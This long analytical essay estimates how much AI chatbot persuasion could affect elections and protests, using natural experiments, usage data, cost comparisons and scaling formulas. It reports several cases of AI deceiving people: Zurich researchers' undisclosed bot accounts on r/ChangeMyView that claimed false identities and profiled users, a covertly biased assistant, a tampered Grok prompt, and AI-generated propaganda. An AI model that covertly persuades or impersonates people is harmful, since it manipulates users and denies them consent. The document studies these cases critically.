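### How to read a persuasion score

Company reports and academic papers often describe how persuasive a model is with a single number from a survey experiment. To estimate what that number means for a population, a reader can use

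average change ≈ S × e × d × r,

where S is the score, e is the share of people who encounter such persuasion in ordinary use, d is the strength of what they encounter compared with the test conversation, and r is the share of the effect that remains when it matters, for example on election day. In the field experiment, S was 0.36 and e was 0.51. The table above implies that d was about 0.4 and r about 0.5, and the product is about 0.04, close to the measured 0.034. The match is no surprise, because d and r come from the same data, but it shows how quickly a large score can shrink.

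Suppose a campaign builds a chatbot as persuasive as the best one that Hackenburg and colleagues describe, with an effect of 15.9 points. If 2 percent of voters have a full conversation with it a month before the election, and 40 percent of the effect remains on election day, average opinion moves by 15.9 × 0.02 × 0.4, or about 0.13 points. To move average opinion by a full point, the chatbot would need to have such conversations with about 16 percent of voters. Any effect of the activity that the chatbot replaced would have to be subtracted from these gains.

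The formula assumes that people who encounter the persuasion in ordinary life respond like paid participants, but they may not. Lin and colleagues found smaller effects among people who were more involved in politics and larger effects among people who trusted AI more. People who choose to discuss an election with a chatbot may well be both more involved in politics and more trusting of AI, so the score could be too high or too low for them.

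For most published scores, e is the least certain number. Survey experiments cannot measure it because the researchers set it to 100 percent, so it has to come from usage records or from an experiment that leaves people free to ignore the subject. It can also change quickly. In the field experiment, a news story and some suggested topics nearly doubled the share of people reached in three weeks, so a company can make an old estimate of e obsolete by redesigning its home page, without changing the model.

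## Finding natural experiments in the use of AI

Usage records can show how often voters discuss politics with a chatbot, but not what those voters would have thought or done without it. The VK study got this kind of comparison from chance differences in which towns the founder's fellow students came from. For AI, comparisons could come from staggered launches, a national ban, server failures and an unauthorized change to a chatbot's instructions. Economists have already used some of these events to study work and trading. The few political studies so far mostly examine texts and measure little of what readers then believe or do.

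### A launch that reaches everyone at once

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and people in most countries could use it from the first day. This left no neighboring region without access to serve as a comparison group, so Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) used the previous year instead in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum, covering September 2022 to February 2023 and the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment by how closely its wording matched speeches by Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

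After ChatGPT launched, liberals wrote more like Democrats and conservatives more like Republicans, compared with the same weeks a year before. The shift would move a median author into the most extreme 30 percent of their side. Comments also became less toxic. Wang and colleagues suggest that people were writing replies with ChatGPT, which tends to agree politely with whatever it is answering.

However, the comparison year could create a false appearance of polarization. Wang and colleagues classed users as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to November 2021, which overlaps with the comparison period. Suppose a centrist whose usual score is 0 happens to use Democratic phrases that autumn, scores −0.1 (negative scores are liberal), and is classed as a liberal. By winter the person is back at 0, a move of 0.1 to the right. A year later they score 0 both before and after ChatGPT's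 launch. The difference-in-differences estimate is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, which looks like a move to the left caused by ChatGPT. Likewise, centrists who happened to sound conservative would seem to move right. This error would be largest among people who comment rarely, because their averages are the noisiest, and Wang and colleagues found polarization mainly among less active users. They tested whether the 2022 midterm elections could explain their result, but ruling out the midterms does not remove this error.

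Wang and colleagues had no record of who used ChatGPT, so they relied on software that estimates whether a person wrote a text. They labeled the 30 percent of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted. Three-quarters of the months in the study came before ChatGPT existed, so many of the labeled comments must have been written by people. Random errors average out over millions of comments, as they point out, but consistent errors on long or formal comments do not.

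When everyone gets a technology at once, researchers can also compare groups that have more use for it with groups that have less. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses where students could easily hand their work to a chatbot with courses where they could not, before and after ChatGPT's launch. A political version might compare countries whose languages chatbots handle well with countries whose languages they handle badly. This design measures only the difference in AI's effect between the groups. If AI added three protests a year in the first group and one in the second, the estimate would be two, and it would miss the one protest a year that AI added in both. According to the university study, ChatGPT's abilities, students' use of it and teachers' rules also changed after the launch, so the period after it covers several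 different treatments.

### Features that arrive country by country

Companies often release a feature in some countries before others. Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries at the top of search results, in the United States in May 2024 and elsewhere later. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compares traffic to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly did not yet have the summaries. Traffic to the English articles fell by about 15 percent, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Because people all over the world read English Wikipedia, language is an imperfect stand-in for country, which probably makes the estimate too small.

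A study of what voters know could use the same dates. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) maps the share of searches that returned AI summaries. It compares seven countries that had the summaries in 2024, seven that got them in 2025, and seven that had few or none in either year. But Google chose the order in which countries got them, much as phone companies chose where to build masts. If it waited longer in countries with strict regulators or tense elections, those countries would be a poor guide to what would have happened elsewhere without the summaries.

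A wrong start date also distorts the result. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compares Reddit communities that were more and less exposed to Google's AI summaries. It uses August 15, 2024, when Google expanded the summaries abroad, as the start date. American users had had them since May, so the "before" period already included part of the effect. Rerunning the analysis from May gave a 10 percent rise in daily comments, smaller than the estimate from August.

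### AI-written petitions on Change.org

The best political example of a staggered release comes from Change.org, a petition website. In 2023 it added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access ten weeks before those in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, collected 1.5 million petitions and used about 277,000 of them to compare the four countries.

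| | Typical value | Estimated change from access (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +55 words (49 to 62) |
| Median reading level | 8th grade | +1.5 grades (1.2 to 1.8) |
| Average similarity between petitions (−1 to 1) | 0.58 | +0.055 (0.051 to 0.059) |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | about 27% | −1.1 points (−4.1 to 1.9) |
| Share with at least 10 signatures | 28% | −4.7 points (−7.7 to −1.6) |

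Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in petition titles, which had once relied on "stop" and "let". Volunteers who rated a sample found the petitions by people with access to AI better written and more persuasive. Yet fewer of these petitions reached ten signatures, the opposite of what a test that scored only the text would have predicted. The number of people writing petitions did not change.

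Corpus and colleagues suggest that people care less about a petition they did not write and so do less to promote it. This would matter a lot, because most signatures come through friends and social networks. Readers may also have suspected that the petitions were written with AI, or the drafts may have lacked local detail.

The estimates are intent-to-treat effects of access to the tool. Corpus and colleagues estimate that writers used the tool for over half of the petitions written with access. If access mattered only through use, the share reaching ten signatures fell by at most about 9 percentage points (4.65 / 0.5) among petitions whose writers used the tool. Everyone could already draft a petition with ChatGPT, so the study measures the additional effect of a built-in tool.

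The main comparison depends on one country, Australia, which held a national referendum on October 14, 2023, around the start of the ten weeks. The results were similar when Corpus and colleagues added New Zealand and India. They also found that people who wrote one petition without the tool and a later one with it did worse the second time. However, people who had the tool both times also did worse with their second petition, by at least as much, which weakens this evidence.

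The result is compatible with the British experiments, in which a conversation with AI raised petition signing. The AI in those experiments spoke directly to possible signers, whereas on Change.org it only drafted text that somebody still had to spread.

### A propaganda site that started using AI

Most propagandists hide their methods, but the articles on DC Weekly, a fake American news site linked to Russia, revealed when it began using AI. The site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word until September 20, 2023, when original wording began to appear, along with stray notes from a language model, one of which mentioned OpenAI's GPT-3. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares 22,889 articles from before and after that date.

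After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day, on a wider range of subjects. It had slowed down in the two months before the switch, perhaps because its operators were preparing for it. Wack and colleagues therefore used the busier earlier months as the baseline, to avoid exaggerating the gain. They also showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after. Both sets made readers agree more with the articles' main claims, and the two did not differ significantly in persuasiveness or in how credible the site seemed.

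The operators chose when to adopt AI, as governments choose when to cut the internet, and they may have hired staff or changed their aims at the same time. They also switched sources, from hyperpartisan sites to Fox News and Russian state media. Hamas attacked Israel two and a half weeks later, which gave news sites more to publish. Wack and colleagues had no similar site that kept copying by hand to show how much output would have grown without AI.

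The study measured articles rather than readers, so it identifies AI's effect on one producer's output. If each article drew as many readers as before, publishing 2.4 times as many articles meant 2.4 times the exposure. If the site had a fixed audience that read three articles a day, the extra articles added no exposure. The ordinary articles served mainly as cover for a few invented stories, such as one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts, and having more of them may or may not help such a story spread. The operators also carelessly left the model's notes in their articles, and more careful operators may use AI better.

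### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and lifted the block about four weeks later. These concerns were unrelated to unrest or elections, so the block's timing is much better suited to a natural experiment than that of most shutdowns. Economists measured the block's effect on programmers using GitHub, a website that records each change users make to shared code.

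Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported a large drop in output within weeks of the ban. A year later they replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reported quite different results. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban over four months in *Beyond Code*.

| | Programmers compared | Result of losing ChatGPT |
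|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Over 8,000 in Italy and other European countries | Output down about 50% for two business days, then a recovery |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | No systematic overall effect. Less experienced users about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Output down 6.4% over four weeks, and 15.2% among novices |

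The newer studies disagree even about the direction of the effect on beginners. Bonabi and colleagues argue that Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper looked at too short a period, four working days on either side of the ban. But their own estimate for the first week, which covers almost the same days, was a drop of 8 percent. The choice of measure may explain more of the disagreement than the length of the period. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a programmer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each one did, so only the second measure would pick up a programmer who went from ten changes to eight.

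The studies even differ on what Italians could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Bard and Claude were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues checked the release dates and found that neither had reached Europe yet. Tentative evidence also suggests that Italians quickly turned to VPNs. Bonabi and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at the first week, before many people would have started using them.

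Stock prices suggest a larger effect. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies more exposed to the technology lost about 9 percent of their value during the ban relative to less exposed ones. But investors were guessing at future profits and may have feared that the ban would last.

None of these studies measured a political outcome, but the same comparison would work for petitions, donations or posts on political forums. It would estimate the effect of losing one chatbot for four weeks, four months after its launch. It could not show the effect of AI on Italian politics, because Italians could still read AI-written posts from abroad. A ban also would not stop a campaign from using an open model it had already downloaded. Hackenburg and colleagues made a laptop-sized model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a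 ban today might affect ordinary users but not determined propagandists.

In a newer set of bans, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January 2026 (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The Philippines blocked it from January 16 to 21 (ContentAsia, *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block*). The governments acted because of sexual images, so the timing was again unrelated to politics. But by then, anyone who lost Grok could open another chatbot within seconds. A study of these bans would therefore measure Grok's uplift over its rivals, which could be close to zero even if chatbots as a group had a large effect.

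### When the service fails

Outages of AI services are usually unplanned and short. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that US stock trading volume fell while ChatGPT was down. They used eight outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, averaging about two hours each. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, puts the fall at roughly 10 percent of normal volume. The drop began about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies that had just released news.

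Sixteen hours of outages were enough because exchanges record every trade to a fraction of a second. Votes and marches happen too rarely to be studied this way. A two-hour outage also interrupts few political conversations. Velez and colleagues cite figures for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from the last week of September 2026. About 0.51 percent of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation. At those rates, if an outage stopped a million American conversations, about 5,100 would have concerned elections or voting and about 100 would have included a request for a voting recommendation.

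Outages could be more useful for finding AI-written content that nobody has labeled. Suppose a political forum normally gets 1,000 comments an hour but gets 960 when ChatGPT is down. That would mean about 4 percent of the comments depended on ChatGPT, and the researcher can estimate this without guessing who wrote any of them. The true share would be higher if some people switched to another model. If the forum got 40 extra comments in the hour after service returned, people had only postponed them.

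Switching makes every such design weaker over time. He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, used 21 full ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024 and justified the choice by ChatGPT's 77 percent share of traffic to AI tools. As users spread across services, one company's outage will remove less AI use. Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic therefore combined outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to LeCompte (2026), in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*

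### A sudden change in Grok's instructions

For a few hours in May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. The episode has a precise start, since 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that someone changed the chatbot's instructions on the social network X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that the change had bypassed its normal review.

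In principle, a researcher could compare people who asked Grok about baseball that morning with people who asked similar questions a day earlier, and check whether their later posts about South Africa differed. This could show the effect of a few crude, off-topic messages, but that effect would be hard to separate from the effect of the news. The first group of white South African refugees had arrived in the United States two days before, and the press soon covered Grok's replies as well. The replies were also so strange that many readers probably reacted against them.

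One advantage of Grok for researchers is that people question it in public on X, whereas conversations with most chatbots are private. *Asking Grok* (2026) analyzes 169,137 of these public exchanges. But 76.8 percent of the users in that study asked only once, so researchers could rarely compare the same person before and after a change. The data can also disappear. An AFP report on SpaceDaily describes Grok deleting the controversial replies after a backlash, so only someone already collecting them would have a full set.

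*xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that xAI published Grok's instructions on GitHub after the episode. A public history of instructions would also let researchers date quieter changes, which would make better natural experiments than a scandal. It would not reveal changes made by retraining the model.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich created their own experiment by running AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025, without the users' knowledge. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. For each post, AI models wrote 16 replies, another model picked the best, and an account posted it after a random delay. In one version, software first guessed the poster's age, gender,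 ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts.

This had advantages as a test of persuasion. The forum's users came to argue on their own initiative and without pay, and the deltas recorded changes of mind without a survey.

The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. Users objected that they had never consented, that the forum bans undisclosed automation and that the software had profiled them. The accounts had also claimed false identities, including that of a trauma counselor. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the paper was taken down, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

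Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. In 43 percent, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal experience. About 65 percent appealed to personal experience and 75 percent to outside sources, while earlier research on the forum found that most human arguments make no claim to authority. They used a language model to label the comments and checked only some of the labels by hand.

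Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis shows what tactics the AI used, but not how well they worked. The released comments don't come with labels for the model or version of the experiment that produced each one, so nobody can tell from them whether profiling users made the AI more persuasive. Jaidka and Ahmed also had no human replies from the same threads, which would have been the natural baseline. Some of the accounts arguing with the AI may also have been bots.

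Hidden persuasion could have been studied without keeping the experiment itself secret. Velez and colleagues also kept their assistant's instruction secret, but their participants had volunteered for a study. Even if this made people more alert, getting their consent was worth that modest drawback.

### What companies would need to share

Companies could answer many of these questions with data they already hold. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, gave randomly chosen customer service staff an AI assistant and logged who used it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) could therefore estimate the effects of both having access to the tool and using it. The tool cut the share of dissatisfied customers by 5.4 percentage points from 35 percent. A political study needs the same kinds of data on who could use a feature, who did, and what happened next.

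Change.org tested its writing tool on some users for 27 weeks before the full launch. This test should have been a better experiment than the launch itself, but Corpus and colleagues did not know which users had the tool, so they had to drop those weeks and 82,781 petitions. That left a gap between their "before" and "after" periods, during which the four countries may have diverged for other reasons.

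Usage logs can also make a small effect detectable. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference δ in the share of people who do something, a study needs roughly

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

people in each group, where p is the usual share. Suppose a company delays a new election guide for a random half of its users, 5 percent of users ask about the election, and the guide raises turnout among them by 2 points, from 50 percent. Across all users the effect is only 0.1 points, so the study needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.001², or 4 million people in each group. If the logs show who asked about the election in both groups, the researchers can compare only those people. The effect is then 2 points and they need 10,000 in each group, or 20,000 people from about 400,000 users. They must identify these people by what they asked before seeing any guide, or the guide itself could change who gets counted.

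Delaying a feature for some users is easier to defend than secretly arguing with them, since companies already release features gradually. The company would need to let outside researchers control the analysis, as Meta did in 2020. It would also need users' consent to match them with public voting records. Researchers could use a dated archive of models and instructions to check whether the treatment changed during the study. If people can easily pass on what they learn, the company could delay the feature for whole towns instead of for individual users.

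Researchers cannot tell from chatbot companies' logs how many people read AI-written posts without knowing it. They would need social media platforms to share a list of the accounts they have identified as automated, with the dates and how many people saw each post. Platforms miss some of these accounts, so even the full list would give only a minimum number of readers. Researchers could check the list by testing whether it includes the accounts that go quiet when a model has an outage.

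## Scaling up from one person to an election or a movement

Usage logs and experiments describe individuals, but an election turns on totals. To get from one to the other, a researcher multiplies along a chain and then subtracts:

net votes gained ≈ (people reached × share exposed × effect per exposure × share that lasts) − votes the displaced activity would have won − votes that opponents win back.

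Suppose a party builds a chatbot that 2 million people use, and 5 percent of them, or 100,000 people, discuss the election with it. If the chatbot persuades one in ten of those people, it wins over 10,000, and if 40 percent of the effect lasts until election day, 4,000 remain. The advertisements the chatbot replaced would have won 1,500 lasting votes from the same people, and a rival party's chatbot wins back 2,000. The party's net gain is 500 votes, even though its chatbot initially persuaded 10,000 people.

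A party deciding whether to build a chatbot should leave out the last subtraction, as with the rival campaigns described earlier, unless its chatbot would prompt its rival to build one too.

A voter who switches sides changes the margin between two parties by two votes, while a new voter changes it by one. *The Political Impact of Media Bias* therefore separately calculates the share of Democratic voters that the American channel Fox News caused to switch to the Republicans and the share of nonvoters it caused to turn out.

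### The persuasion rate

Studies of canvassing, television and chatbots reach very different shares of their audiences, so their raw effects are hard to compare. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan dealt with this in a 2007 study of Fox News by calculating a persuasion rate. It is the percentage of people who change their behavior, among those who receive a message and were not already doing what it asks. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, give the formula as

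f = 100 × (y(T) − y(C)) / (e(T) − e(C)) × 1 / (1 − y(0)).

Here y(T) and y(C) are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action the message promotes, e(T) and e(C) are the shares who receive the message, and y(0) is the share who would have taken that action without any message. When y(0) is unknown, researchers use y(C) instead.

In 1998 canvassers went door to door in New Haven, Connecticut, urging people to vote. Turnout was 47.2 percent in the group they tried to visit and 44.8 percent in the control group, a difference of 2.4 points. They reached 27.9 percent of the people on their list. The persuasion rate, which is the share of people reached who voted but would not have otherwise, out of all those reached who would not have otherwise voted, is 100 × 0.024 / (0.279 × 0.552), or 15.6 percent.

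A high persuasion rate can produce a small total effect if few new people are exposed. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the rate for Fox News at 11.6 percent, but the channel's arrival on local cable raised the Republican vote share by only 0.4 points because it added 3.7 percent of residents to the audience.

The eight-week field experiment with a covertly biased assistant allows a similar calculation for AI. The assistant had an effect of 1 point in a group in which 51 percent received an argument. The last factor in the formula cannot be smaller than 1, so the persuasion rate was at least 2 percent. In the open conversations that Velez and colleagues used for comparison, everyone received the message and support moved by 21 points, so the rate was at least 21 percent. That is higher than any rate for voters in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's table, where the highest is 20.4 percent, for phone calls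 urging young people to vote. But most of those older studies measured real turnout or votes days or years later, while Velez and colleagues measured what people said about a hypothetical ballot within minutes of the conversation.

### What the field experiment implies for a million users

If a million chatbot users each had an open persuasive conversation, a 21-point effect would change the stated position of 210,000 of them (95 percent confidence interval: 169,000 to 249,000). If they instead used the covert assistant for eight weeks, the 1-point effect would change the position of 10,000, with an interval from 16,000 people moving away from the position the assistant promotes to 37,000 moving toward it.

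In a state with 5 million voters and a margin of half a point, 12,500 people would have to switch sides to tie the election. The covert estimate of 10,000 falls just short of that, and its interval includes both no effect and nearly three times the number needed.

Even the 210,000 overstates what one side could gain, because Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against each person's own view. It pushed supporters of a basic income toward opposing it and opponents toward supporting it. A company that wanted more support for the policy could win converts only among the roughly 40 percent of participants who did not support it at the start, which would cut the 210,000 by more than half. Opponents also moved only about half as far as supporters in the open conversation (0.22 standard deviations against 0.42).

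### How often people bring up politics

The number of open conversations depends mostly on users. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude. In the September figures, which Velez and colleagues cite, 0.51 percent of American conversations were about elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in 0.01 percent. The share that touched on politics, public policy or social issues was 5.75 percent.

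The share depends heavily on the definition used. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which also draws on Anthropic's data, puts politics at about half a percent of American conversations, less than a tenth of the 5.75 percent. It finds that only 3 percent of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

Timing also matters because persuasion fades. Free Systems found that the political share rose by about 20 percent in states that held primaries in May. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10 percent of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. The effect of a persuasive answer that day would have almost no time to fade, although some users had presumably voted already.

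None of these percentages are shares of people. If each user has 40 conversations a month and 0.51 percent of them concern elections, a million users have about 204,000 election conversations a month. If every conversation is equally likely to turn to elections, about 18 percent of users have at least one. If all the election conversations come from a small group of enthusiasts who have ten each, only 2 percent of users do. A biased chatbot would reach nine times as many people in the first case as in the second, and the published percentages are consistent with both. Velez and colleagues expect that the people who raise politics are the most politically engaged, whose views are usually the hardest to change.

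Under the same assumption, the chatbot would receive 4,000 requests a month for a voting recommendation. If each came from a different person, and the chatbot answered every one with an openly persuasive conversation, about 840 people would change their position.

| Among a million users | People whose stated position changes |
|---|---|
| Everyone has an open persuasive conversation, measured minutes later | 210,000 |
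| The same, if 40 percent of the effect lasts | 84,000 |
| Everyone uses the covert assistant for eight weeks | 10,000 (−16,000 to 37,000) |
| 2 percent have an open conversation and 40 percent of the effect lasts | 1,700 |
| Only those who ask how to vote have one, measured minutes later | 840 |

The rows about open conversations use the same chatbot and the same measured effect, but their results differ by a factor of up to 250 because exposure and fading vary.

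### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign can also pay for exposure, so we also need to know how many votes a dollar buys. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with video advertising on that basis. This is the earlier experiment in which AI and advertisements were about equally persuasive. A three-minute video and a conversation with a chatbot each raised support for lower college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 points at first and about 5 points five weeks later.

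The researchers then tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. Advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered no reward cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. A second set of advertisements offered $1 for a conversation, and the third method was a paid survey panel, Prolific. For the comparison, they used unskippable YouTube video advertisements.

| Method | Cost per contact | Lasting effect assumed | Cost per persuaded voter |
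|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 reward, through Meta advertisements | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper than advertisements because Chen and colleagues assumed that 100 percent of a chatbot's effect in a survey would survive in the real world, but only 1 percent of an advertisement's. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate the share for advertisements. The median answer was 14 percent, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent. Using 1 percent reduces an advertisement's effect from 5 points to 0.05.

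If *d* is the share of the advertisement's effect that survives, its cost per persuaded voter is $0.05 / (0.05 × d), or $1 / d. At 1 percent that is $100, but at the experts' median it is about $7, far less than the cheapest chatbot costs even if the chatbot's whole effect survives. Choosing 1 percent was cautious in that it made AI look more dangerous. Chen and colleagues also used the higher of two estimates of YouTube's prices, $50 per thousand views. Google's own data implied $2.70 to $8.10, and at those prices an advertisement would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even at 1 percent.

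It is reasonable to discount chatbots less than advertisements, since a person who types a reply is paying attention, but 100 percent is too generous. The 55 conversations include anyone who wrote even one message, while the typical survey participant wrote four. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the people they recruited through Meta engaged less than those from the survey panel.

Newer models do not change this much, because most of the cost is in getting someone to start talking, which a better model does not reduce. In the later test against advertisements, chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive, which would lower the range from $48–$74 to $32–$49.

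Chatbots are also harder to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so reaching all of them with a chatbot would yield about 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the $1 offer, 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and yield 21,000 votes at the 1 percent discount or 294,000 at the experts' median.

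### People dislike being canvassed by AI

Using AI for outreach may harm a campaign's reputation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a planned conversation about a political issue that mattered to them. They randomly varied whether the conversation would be with a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether its purpose was to inform or to persuade.

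People in both countries rated outreach by AI as less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own views. They also thought worse of the organization behind it and were more inclined to avoid its future campaigns. The use of AI did not consistently reduce willingness to take part, the sixth outcome. Stating an intention to persuade worsened ratings on almost every outcome, including willingness to take part among people in Britain.

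The participants judged a description and never talked to a chatbot, so the study measures attitudes toward the idea. The label seems to matter less once a conversation begins. Chen and colleagues told some participants that their chatbot was a human and others that it was an AI, and found no difference in persuasion. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* cautions that people may see an AI as more neutral in a study than in a campaign. A campaign that uses AI openly could therefore persuade the few people who talk to it and annoy some of the many who only hear about it. An estimate based only on conversations would miss the second group.

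### A check against past campaigns

Campaigns' long record of trying to change votes gives a rough idea of which predictions about AI are plausible. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was close to zero. Tactics that worked early usually stopped working as the election approached.

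Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck also found small effects in 59 advertising experiments, whatever the message, sender or audience. Velez and colleagues note that their covert assistant's effect, about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, is comparable to an advertisement's effect on how people rate a candidate.

In decades of use, mail, phone calls and advertisements have hardly ever moved a presidential vote by several points. A chatbot could do so, because it could hold a long, well-informed conversation with every willing voter, which no campaign could previously afford. But predicting such a shift requires evidence of how many voters would talk to the chatbot and how long the effect would last, as well as a large effect in a survey.

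The evidence also suggests that AI could matter more in contests where voters have no party label to guide them. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns change minds more easily in such contests, which include primaries and ballot measures. Anthropic found that Claude's users mostly wanted information, but were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. In those contests, people are both easier to persuade and more likely to ask a chatbot for help deciding. Campaigns can also raise turnout, even in highly competitive elections.

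We can learn little about the effects of years of steady exposure from experiments that add one more message to a busy campaign. The economist Ali Yurukoglu, who helped build a statistical model of American cable news, told the American Economic Association that removing one channel could swing vote shares by up to 6 or 7 percent in later years. That estimate comes from a simulation. Still, a slant in an AI assistant that people use every day for a decade may affect them more like a cable channel than a single advertisement, and an eight-week experiment is too short to find out.

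### Why protests do not grow in proportion

Votes add up, so 10,000 persuaded voters count for about ten times as much as 1,000. Protests work differently because each person's decision to join depends on what others do. In Hassanpour's account of Cairo, people join once enough of their contacts are marching. The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the underlying idea in 1978.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot alone, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and all 100 end up rioting. If someone who needs to see two rioters takes the place of the person who needs to see one, the first person riots alone and nobody follows, although 99 of the 100 people are the same as before.

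If a chatbot made that one person slightly bolder, it would add 99 rioters, but if it did the same to the person who waits for 50 others, it would add none. An experiment on individuals would record the same small change in both cases.

The same thing can happen as a technology spreads. Suppose a town has 50 people who will march whatever happens, 100 who will march if at least 100 others do, and 300 who will march if at least 200 others do. The other 550 would normally stay at home, but a campaign's chatbot can persuade some of them to march whatever happens.

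| People the chatbot persuades | Total marchers | Uplift | Uplift per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | |
| 20 | 70 | 20 | 1 |
| 40 | 90 | 40 | 1 |
| 50 | 500 | 450 | 9 |
| 100 | 550 | 500 | 5 |

A pilot that persuaded 40 people would bring out 40 marchers, which would suggest that each convert adds one. But persuading ten more people would add 410 marchers, for a total of 450. A researcher who studied only a campaign that persuaded 50 people would see nine marchers per convert and overestimate the turnout from 100 converts at 900.

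The Russian network VK affected protest only once a substantial share of a city's residents had joined. Granovetter's model may explain this, but a simpler explanation is that a network is of little use for organizing until enough of your friends are on it. Either way, scaling up the per-user effect from cities with few users would have predicted no effect anywhere. Scaling up can also overestimate the effect if people are less likely to protest when they expect a larger crowd, as the Hong Kong students were.

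For unrest, an average effect across places can therefore be a poor summary. If a chatbot persuades 40 people in each of 95 towns like the one above and 50 in each of five others, the average uplift is about 60 marchers, which is wrong for every town. It is more useful to estimate the chance that a place tips and the size of the protest if it does. Researchers rarely know people's thresholds in advance, so these estimates will usually be wide ranges.

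AI might also affect thresholds without persuading anyone, because people act on how many others they think will come. Fake accounts that announce they are marching could convince hesitant people that a crowd is forming. Depending on the movement, that could bring people out or let them feel they can stay home, and those who do go will discover the deception if they find the square empty.

### How large a study has to be

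An effect can be large enough to decide an election and still be far too small for most studies to see. Take a two-party election that ends 50.25 to 49.75. Moving a quarter of a point of the vote from the winner to the loser would tie it. With the formula from the discussion of company data, n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / δ², a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting that shift needs

16 × 0.25 / 0.0025² = 640,000 people in each group.

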